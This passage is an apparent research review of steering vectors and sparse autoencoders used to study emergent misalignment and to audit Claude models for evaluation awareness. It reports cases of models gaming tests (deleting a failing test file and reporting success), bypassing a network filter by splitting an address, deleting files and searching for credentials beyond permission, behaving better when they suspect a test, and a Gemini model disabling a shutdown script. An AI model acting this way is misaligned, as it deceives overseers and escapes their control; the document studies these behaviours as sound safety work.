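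The two comparisons were delayed for different reasons. Turner's group compared steering with prompting early on, but on a model that made prompting look weak, and the group could hardly have known this until a better model arrived. Linear probes had been strong and easy to run for years, so SAE researchers could have compared SAEs with them as soon as they had a dictionary for a capable open model, but most were measuring reconstruction instead.

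## Emergent misalignment, studied with both methods

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. The finetuned model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow bad data makes a model behave badly in general. The problem was not designed to suit steering vectors or sparse autoencoders, but researchers had applied both to it within a few months.

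The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the insecure code can't be the whole cause, and the apparent intent behind it seems to matter.

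### Comparing GPT-4o before and after finetuning

In June 2025, OpenAI published the main SAE study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). It first showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. The researchers generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and finetuning GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

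To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. Their method, model diffing, has four steps:

1. Run the model before and after finetuning on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, and subtract each feature's average activation before from its average after.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased and keep 1,000 candidates.
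3. Steer the original model with each candidate, and keep the features that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Then subtract the same features in the misaligned models and check that behaviour improves.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly to work out what they represent.

This left ten features. The most powerful was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. Several of the others concerned sarcasm.

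Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that finetuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, who also do other bad things. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to the first part. It found that directions for several character traits had formed by about 0.22% of the way through the training of OLMo-3, an open model, and that these early directions could still steer the finished chat model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

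The toxic persona feature also detected misalignment well, separating every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the main misalignment test. That test detected misalignment only when bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored zero on the main test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

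An internal signal that appears before a model fails the usual test is close to what supporters of interpretability had hoped for. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, though, they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it. When they repeated the first part of the search on the finetuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But somebody looking for an unknown fault would have had to recognise those features among the 100 without a behaviour to test them against.

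### Repairing the model with more training

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment without using a sparse autoencoder. They took the model finetuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, though the paper gives 120). This reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

The repair is probably less complete than these scores suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding data.

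In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that finetuning had weakened. The most weakened feature was normally most active where the assistant begins its reply, and seemed to represent the model's usual helpful manner. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Turning down many of the protective features in the original model did little harm, so their loss alone doesn't explain the bad behaviour.

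### One direction from two averages

Around the time of the OpenAI study, a small group including Anna Soligo and Edward Turner (not the Alex Turner of ActAdd) found a way to control the same behaviour that took far fewer resources. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the group first made the problem easier to study by producing emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. A LoRA correction to a single weight matrix was enough to produce the misalignment, even at rank 1, where B has one column and A has one row. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that the group used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

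Soligo and colleagues then computed the difference-in-means vector v between one misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding v to the original model made that model misaligned. To test the reverse, they removed the direction from misaligned models. If v has length 1, the operation is

h' = h − (h·v)·v,

which sets the activation's component along v to zero and leaves everything else alone. The vector came from one finetune, but removing it made many different misaligned finetunes more aligned, so they appeared to share a direction.

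Nadaf later found consistent results in Qwen2.5-14B, where directions from independently finetuned models had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. Nadaf also extracted a small set of persona directions from the model before any bad finetuning, by having it read the same answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Removing these directions throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may partly explain why it didn't become misaligned.

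Nadaf did not find the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found in GPT-4o, where finetuning on insecure code led to more misalignment than finetuning on the educational version of the code. In this model the contrast was if anything reversed, with misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after finetuning on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after finetuning on the educational version.

### From a description of a trait to a vector

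*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues) came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program in the summer of 2025, with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentor. It automated the steering approach, so that a user supplies only a trait's name and description. It mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

According to *PERSONA* (2026), which reuses the pipeline, a strong language model turns the trait description into five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The strong model also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, half for making the vector and half for checking it, and a rubric that another model uses to score answers from 0 to 100. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language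 Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pipeline keeps only the answers in which the prompt had its intended effect. The pipeline then takes the difference-in-means, as CAA does, but over whole answers the model wrote instead of the letters of multiple-choice answers.

The vector can be used to monitor a trait as well as to steer it. Projecting the model's activations onto the vector gives a single number, and a rise in that number during a conversation or after finetuning suggests that the trait has grown stronger. The same measurement can flag proposed training examples that are likely to strengthen the trait. VentureBeat's *New Persona Vectors from Anthropic Let You Decode and Direct an LLM's Personality* reports that this screening caught some examples that looked harmless to people and that a language model judge had missed. If that holds widely, the screening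 has an advantage over the obvious baseline of having a language model judge the examples.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found some traits for which the standard pipeline couldn't extract a vector, though a vector from a related finetuned model could be used instead.

### Adding the bad trait during training

The most original idea in *Persona Vectors* was preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model is being finetuned and removes it afterwards. This can keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose fitting the bad data requires an activation of 3 along the "evil" direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they produce the 3. If the researcher adds the 3 instead, training doesn't need to change the weights in that direction, and the activation returns to 0 when she removes the vector. If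 she adds 5, training changes the weights until they produce −2, and the finished model has less of the trait than it started with.

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi tried this on a more ordinary problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. They then compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level.

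| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 6% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 93% |
| Steering against hallucination after finetuning | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering kept 84% of the model's gains, while steering afterwards kept 36%. Preventative steering also left scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, intact. Chen and Arditi call the loss of accuracy slight, but the share of wrong answers tripled from 7% to 21%.

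Kaczér and colleagues, mostly at the University of Bonn, tested preventative steering independently. It was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in ordinary finetuning and kept the answers coherent. But in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all, probably because the model learns from its own answers and the vector spoils them. Steering also made it harder to teach narrow bad behaviour on purpose, which a company building a detector of insecure code might legitimately want to do.

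Inoculation prompting is a baseline that uses the same idea without a vector. During training, the model is given an instruction saying that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and the instruction is dropped afterwards. This prevented emergent misalignment well in a 32-billion-parameter model but less well in a 7-billion-parameter one. The best method overall was to mix ordinary good examples into the training data, chosen because a misaligned model assigned them much lower probability than an aligned one did.

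Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found weaker suppression and unexpected side effects. They finetuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy. Even at the highest strength, preventative steering left hallucination at 70% or more in all three. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same steering reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far larger change than the intended one. Steering against sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B raised that success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run. They also steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi had steered all of them, which may explain the weaker suppression. But the side effects are a good reason not to treat a steady MMLU score as proof of safety.

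### Tests of the persona features on open models

Outsiders couldn't examine OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, but they could apply the method to other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used public dictionaries for four open models, including dictionaries from both Gemma Scope releases. They again found that bad finetuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity.

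Turning up one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which is active on requests for an "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Finetuning itself had never exceeded 35%. The study also included a control that many SAE papers leave out, steering with features picked at random from those that had changed most. In the three models with this control, random features caused coherent misalignment at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for features chosen by their descriptions. So the descriptions did help identify features that cause misalignment, though only about a fifth of the chosen features caused any.

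The repair results were less consistent. Some features reduced misalignment to about 1%, but in Qwen and Gemma 2 the feature that best caused misalignment couldn't reliably remove it. Steering with ordinary vectors can also leave much of the misalignment in place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8% at best.

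Features can also serve as a preventive measure. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B, then added a penalty to finetuning:

loss = ordinary finetuning loss + λ·Σ ReLU(z − z₀)²

For each selected feature, z is its value in the model being trained and z₀ is its value in the original model. The penalty is zero unless finetuning raises the feature's value, and a mirror-image term covers features that finetuning lowers. With features found using bad financial advice, the method reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. In the paper's comparison, this was a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. With prolonged training, the misalignment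 returned, apparently through other features or layers.

### What each method needed, and what it cost

The work on emergent misalignment is better evidence for the usefulness of sparse autoencoders than AxBench or the probing tests were. OpenAI's team used an SAE to find that sarcasm was involved and that the model's ordinary assistant manner had weakened, without having to guess either beforehand. With persona vectors, a researcher finds only the traits she thinks to describe. "Evil" was an easy guess once people had read the misaligned answers, but "sarcastic bad advice" was less obvious. Wang and colleagues wrote that the SAE had let them progress faster than simpler methods did, and that the work made them more optimistic about SAEs.

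The dictionary's advantage is much harder to see when it comes to controlling the behaviour. Soligo and colleagues didn't need a named trait either, only a misaligned model and a way to sort its answers, and their single vector worked across finetunes. The dictionary added a description of the parts. Persona vectors have the different advantage of not requiring a misaligned model. A developer can make a persona vector before the bad finetuning, whereas model diffing and BLOCK-EM both start by comparing a good model with one that is already misaligned.

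Training a dictionary takes far more compute than extracting a persona vector. Five pairs of prompts and 20 questions give 200 combinations. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes ten 300-token answers to each, extracting a persona vector takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o takes about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 70,000 times as much, even if GPT-4o's activations were only as wide as Gemma 2 9B's and OpenAI trained on only 8 billion tokens. The true ratio is probably higher. Vetter's group and BLOCK-EM used dictionaries that others had released, so they didn't need to train their own.

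VentureBeat reports that Anthropic suggested it would use persona vectors to improve future versions of Claude, but this is a stated intention, not a report of use in production training. The clearest report of actual use is for the baseline, inoculation prompting. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) states that developers already use it in frontier models. It requires only one extra sentence in the training prompt, with no vector or dictionary.

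## Both methods in audits of Claude models

The researchers who studied emergent misalignment knew how the model misbehaved before they looked inside it, but an auditor may not know whether anything is wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic published a test of this situation, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned what to believe from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

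Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed, but it could only prompt the model and had no access to the weights or training data.

SAEs can help auditors uncover a hidden objective, but the game is weak evidence that auditors need them. Prompts and data searches also helped, and the losing team may have failed because it lacked the data, not because it lacked an SAE. The data was also unusually revealing because the invented documents described the preferences outright, while a fault that arises by accident may leave no such documents.

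### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the problem of tests that look like tests

Six months later, Anthropic used similar tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's *System Card* (2025) was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Anthropic believed it was the first to audit the internals of a leading language model before release.

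The audit concentrated on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often that a scenario looked like a test, and models that make such remarks rarely go on to do anything harmful. Discarding the answers with these remarks and scoring only the rest would still overstate how well the model behaves if it sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it and behaved better as a result.

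To see what had changed inside the model, Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved during post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The team then looked for the features whose average activation had risen most between an early snapshot and the finished model, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o.

A feature for fake or suspicious content rose the most on two of the four sets of misalignment tests and was among the top five on the other two. Features for fiction, machine-generated text, and AI safety and the online rationalist movement also rose. On one set, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so these features can't just have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

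Someone still had to pick out the important features, because the same top-ten lists included features for JavaScript code, colons in structured data and sexual role-play. The problem was also visible without the dictionary, since the model's remarks about tests had already become more frequent. Another method that needs no dictionary gave similar evidence. The team generated text by exaggerating the differences between Sonnet 4.5's next-word scores and those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. This text described scenarios as tests more often, and often earlier.

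### Steering against evaluation awareness

To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the team subtracted steering vectors at every token, trying 14 in turn. Ten were the directions of SAE features. Four of these features were the ones above, and the team found the other six less systematically, for example by looking for features that pointed the same way as a contrast-pair vector. The remaining four vectors each came from a single contrast pair. Each was the difference between the activations on the last tokens of two prompts, much like the ActAdd vectors of 2023. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." In another, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as simply having a conversation.

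The main test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The table shows Anthropic's results for this and two other tests.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, most effective vectors | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
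| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing evaluation awareness raised misbehaviour from 0% to 8% only for the most effective vectors on one of the three tests, though people often repeat the figure without that qualification. Most of the vectors gave 0–5% on the honeypots, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to overstate an effect. The sample was also small. Nine cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%, so a worst result below Sonnet 4's 11% is weak evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had really improved. The gap between the two models on research sabotage is much better evidence.

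The controls make it more likely that the effect was real. The team also subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced the model's remarks about tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself. But this is a proper control only for the SAE features, because the contrast-pair vectors varied in length, and a longer vector might do more damage whatever its direction.

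Steering affected an earlier snapshot more strongly. Nearly every vector eliminated its remarks about tests, and some raised its misbehaviour above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. Another possibility is that the finished model's recognition of tests was harder to suppress.

In one honeypot, Claude has been passing its employer's trade secrets to students, and a maintenance period gives it a chance to delete the files unnoticed. Without steering, Claude refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, Claude deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic took this as a hint that unspoken awareness of being evaluated had contributed to the refusal, but acknowledged that steering might just have impaired the model's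 reasoning.

The team repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by another AI model, using 50 scenarios. The SAE feature for fake content and the contrast-pair vector for fictional scenarios stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. With the SAE feature suppressed, Claude kept a mine running at full production while a clinic reported 47 patients poisoned by its waste. Most of the new misbehaviour was this kind of compliance, and the model didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

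### What the vectors might also be changing

These experiments are meant to show how a model would behave if it believed a scenario was real. This works only if the vector changes that belief and little else. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that a vector might capture ethical behaviour as well as evaluation awareness, but thought this unlikely because the contrast pairs never mentioned good or bad conduct.

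The testing-versus-conversation vector was the one used in the case of the deleted files. Aranguri and Bloom, who are outside Anthropic, reported that it may also make the model friendlier and more conversational, and a friendlier model might comply more readily for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, cites their criticism and adds that some internal experiments supported it.

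Even if a vector suppressed only the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the results would be hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, discussed similar results for that model, which cooperated more with misuse when steered. The model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, and if so, it would also wonder this when dealing with a real criminal. Suppressing the suspicion would then remove a safeguard that works in ordinary use, and the steered model would behave worse than the one people actually use. Mowshowitz thought this should not be hard to test.

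*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to much of the interpretability work, because Claude models label features, sort the flagged transcripts and grade the results.

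### Monitoring Mythos Preview during training

By early 2026, Anthropic was describing SAE features as a practical tool for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. In April it went further with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it offered only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the company's first large-scale use of SAE features to monitor training. The monitoring had five steps:

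1. Choose concepts to look for, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and use automatically generated contrast pairs to find the matching features.
2. Sample transcripts from training at intervals and record each feature's highest activation in each one.
3. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
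4. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and discard the uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept.
5. Have people review the most worrying groups.

In the first step, the team named the concepts and used labelled examples to find their features. This gave up most of the advantage of a dictionary learned without labels, although the team also added features it had found while investigating individual transcripts.

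The monitoring showed Mythos Preview searching the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, while a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In another case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. This was a valid solution to the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions, and that this might spread to other behaviour, as in emergent misalignment.

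Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring had exposed, but never used the features' activations as a training signal. This was sensible, since a model trained to suppress a feature might learn to misbehave without activating it. The description of the monitoring doesn't compare it with the obvious baseline, a language model that reads the transcripts. This baseline could have caught both cases, because the commands for finding the scoring criteria and emptying the files were in the text. It would have been less likely to detect the signs of guilt.

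### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that nobody had asked for, such as deleting a user's files or overwriting another programmer's work. To study this, Anthropic cut off transcripts of its staff's coding sessions just before the destructive action and steered the model as it continued them.

The vectors included emotion vectors, persona vectors and vectors from the SAE. The team had made the emotion vectors by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who felt different emotions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering with the persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical". In unsteered transcripts, too, destructive actions tended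 to follow higher activity along the positive emotion vectors and lower activity along the negative ones.

Somebody who steered the model towards calm to make it safer would have made it more dangerous. Anthropic suggests that this is because positive emotion vectors push the model to act, while negative ones push it to stop and think.

The effect of an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was just as hard to predict from its label. In Claude 3 Sonnet, turning up a similar feature had made the model write unsafe code. In Mythos Preview, the team tested the feature on a transcript in which the model searched a program's memory for passwords and access keys it had not been given. Turning the feature up strongly made the model refuse to continue because the task was unsafe. Turning it down also reduced the searching, because the idea of searching didn't come up. In some other settings, a moderate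 increase caused more misbehaviour and a larger one caused less. The team thought the feature represented both the risky action and disapproval of it.

The tools were least helpful for explaining where the behaviour came from. A feature's effect often changed during training, so a rise in its activation didn't explain a change in behaviour. In some cases Anthropic found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, which requires no access to activations.

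### Turning activations into text

The Mythos Preview audit also relied on activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to take the activation at one token as input and describe it in ordinary words. Anthropic made the verbalizer for this audit from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic was using the name "natural language autoencoder" for a system that contains a verbalizer. Like a sparse autoencoder, this system learns to rebuild activations, but from a short passage of text instead of a list of active features.

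A verbalizer's description can combine several ideas, such as a worry that a grader will penalise a deleted file. With a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, either one feature must represent that combination or a person must assemble it from several features. But verbalizers also produce false claims, so Anthropic treats a single description with suspicion and regards a concept as solid evidence when it appears repeatedly, especially at several tokens.

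The two tools disagreed in one case. Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying the test files. When its solution broke a sixth test, Mythos Preview deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Nothing it wrote referred to grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens. One described a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

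The SAE had active features for knowingly breaking rules and for harmful or illegal acts, but the team found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because grading came up so often in its descriptions, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This is plausible, since SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. But the model had read in its task instructions that most of its reward would come from passing the tests, so the verbalizer may have been picking up that text rather than a calculation about how to avoid a penalty. The team didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did.

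Anthropic also used verbalizers to measure silent evaluation awareness. In simulated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being in a test, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%, or seven of roughly 2,700 turns. The difference suggests the measure tracks something real, though the real sessions also contained fewer of the extreme situations that make a scenario look like a test.

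### Mythos 5 and the move away from SAE features

For Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic monitored training with probes instead of SAE features. It ran them on every transcript for most of post-training, whereas it had only sampled the transcripts of Mythos Preview. A Claude model then investigated the worst cases, mainly by reading the verbalizer's descriptions. In one case, Mythos 5 was forbidden to use the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web address. The model then split the address into fragments to get past the filter. In its written reasoning, it called this a check on whether the network was working, but the verbalizer described a trick for bypassing the filter.

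Anthropic tried again to measure grader awareness with SAEs and failed. It thought that the dictionaries lacked the right features or that its way of interpreting features was inadequate, probably because grader awareness is made up of several simpler ideas. Using the verbalizer, Anthropic often found grader awareness in certain coding tasks and saw it increase during training. Vectors from contrast pairs supported the first result, since the activations on transcripts that the verbalizer had flagged were closer to those vectors.

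A monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the verbalizer. The Mythos Preview work needed this comparison with a text-based baseline. The comparison would be more convincing with an independent way to tell how many of the extra cases were genuine.

When the team steered against grader awareness, Mythos 5 less often hedged about minor decisions, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its training reward also fell, so the model had probably learned these habits to please the grader. The habits are mostly harmless, and the team saw no large increase in misbehaviour.

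The evaluation-awareness experiment gave weaker results than in 2025. The team tested three vectors, including the old testing-versus-conversation vector, against five control vectors made from irrelevant contrast pairs, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it. Only one of the three, made from prompts about behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced remarks about tests and increased misbehaviour, but some of the controls increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount. The team could not distinguish the effect of the testing-versus-conversation vector from that of the controls. The steering was ten times weaker than for Mythos Preview, which may partly explain the weaker results, but the controls also make the earlier results look less secure.

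Anthropic also compared three measures of evaluation awareness: probes, the verbalizer and the model's answer when asked how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. All three gave higher readings for scenarios that looked more suspicious, but correlated only weakly with one another. Audit scenarios based on real coding sessions resembled ordinary use on the probes, but not on the other two measures.

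The table shows the main tools that Anthropic reported using for each job.

| Job | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training | – | SAE features | Probes |
| Steering against evaluation awareness | SAE features and contrast pairs | Contrast pairs | Contrast pairs |
| Interpreting individual transcripts | SAE features | SAE features and verbalizer | Mainly verbalizer |

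### Decisions that changed, and the credit for them

The clearest practical result is that Anthropic corrected some problems in training after its monitoring exposed them. It found these problems using SAE features in Mythos Preview and probes in Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't list the corrections, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were. It made no change to training in response to grader awareness.

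Activation steering and sparse autoencoders do not appear to have stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which ordinary tests had shown. For Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, the steering experiments mainly gave Anthropic reason to trust its other tests. Anthropic cited the limited effect of steering as one of several reasons it remained fairly confident that it could detect major problems in Mythos 5. Such a result can properly influence a release decision without changing it, but it depends on steering vectors that Anthropic admits may alter more than evaluation awareness.

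Contrast pairs contributed most to the steering experiments. SAE features also worked in 2025, but the later experiments on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 succeeded without them, and making a contrast pair can take as few as two sentences. The SAE dictionary made its distinctive contribution in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. With it, the auditors found that features for fake and fictional content had grown stronger, and they didn't have to specify those features in advance, though the model's own remarks had already given them a good idea of what to look for.

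## What the two histories say about how to scale a research idea

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was soon cited in a debate about how to do this kind of research. On 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team pointed out that, despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, the best method in the audit had been a steering vector made from one pair of prompts. It urged other researchers to try simple methods first. Four days later Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 dictionary, defended a more ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), writing for himself and not for OpenAI.

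### Simple methods first

DeepMind's team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team looks for research that will produce useful results within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that AGI is only two to five years away.

Under its approach, a researcher begins with a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. She then picks a proxy task, something she can measure today that would convince her she was getting closer, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a current model. She first tries prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designs a new method only if these fail. She may also explore without a task in mind, but only for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. By the end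 she needs a task that confirms her idea, even one as modest as correctly predicting what an intervention will do. If she can't find one, she may extend the period once and should then move on.

An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the approach. The researchers gave the model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after they had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's reasoning instead of examining its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model couldn't reconcile the shutdown with its instruction to finish the problems. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This explanation may not cover every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex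 coding models still occasionally resisted.

The team applied the same reasoning to its own work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thought it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on tasks. Reconstruction error had fallen, but nobody knew how low it had to be for a dictionary to be useful. The history supports this criticism, since a probing study that needed only a few thousand prompts changed the team's plans more than all the improvements in reconstruction did.

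Other parts of the advice fit less well. The team is wary of exploring in toy models, very small language models and models trained to misbehave, because the results may not carry over to leading models. But activation steering began with a maze network and GPT-2-XL, and sparse autoencoders began with artificial data and tiny transformers. The time limit wouldn't have hurt steering, which gave striking results within an hour. It might well have ended the early work on sparse autoencoders, since Conjecture's results on a real language model were unclear and the researchers had no practical task on which to confirm them.

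The Sonnet 4.5 audit is also an awkward example. Jack Lindsey, whose Anthropic team ran the steering experiments, told DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during research. DeepMind's team attributes his success partly to unusually good judgement, which it doesn't think most readers should count on having. The team also wrote that the steering experiments had fixed a broken evaluation, but the control vectors in the later Mythos 5 audit make this less certain.

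### Drifting tasks and missed breakthroughs

Improving on a proxy task can stop bringing researchers closer to their actual goal. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss more strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, but it offers no reliable way to tell when this has happened. Alex Turner's group had this problem when its vectors improved TruthfulQA scores but not the model's long answers. Researchers who avoid safety tasks can have it too. SAE researchers used reconstruction error as a proxy, and were misled for longer because few of them checked it against any practical use.

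*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, warns that judging research by success on tasks may crowd out work on understanding models. Working with activations is harder than prompting, so a project that uses them is at a disadvantage when judged only by whether a safety score improved. A project that reveals something about the model without improving the score gets no credit. The post's main example is the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's system for turning activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

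The worry about lost credit is reasonable, since a discovery like OpenAI's, that sarcasm was involved in emergent misalignment, would have earned no credit on AxBench. But it would have passed DeepMind's test, because it led to a prediction that OpenAI could check by steering. A careful team can avoid the problem by choosing tasks that aren't too narrow.

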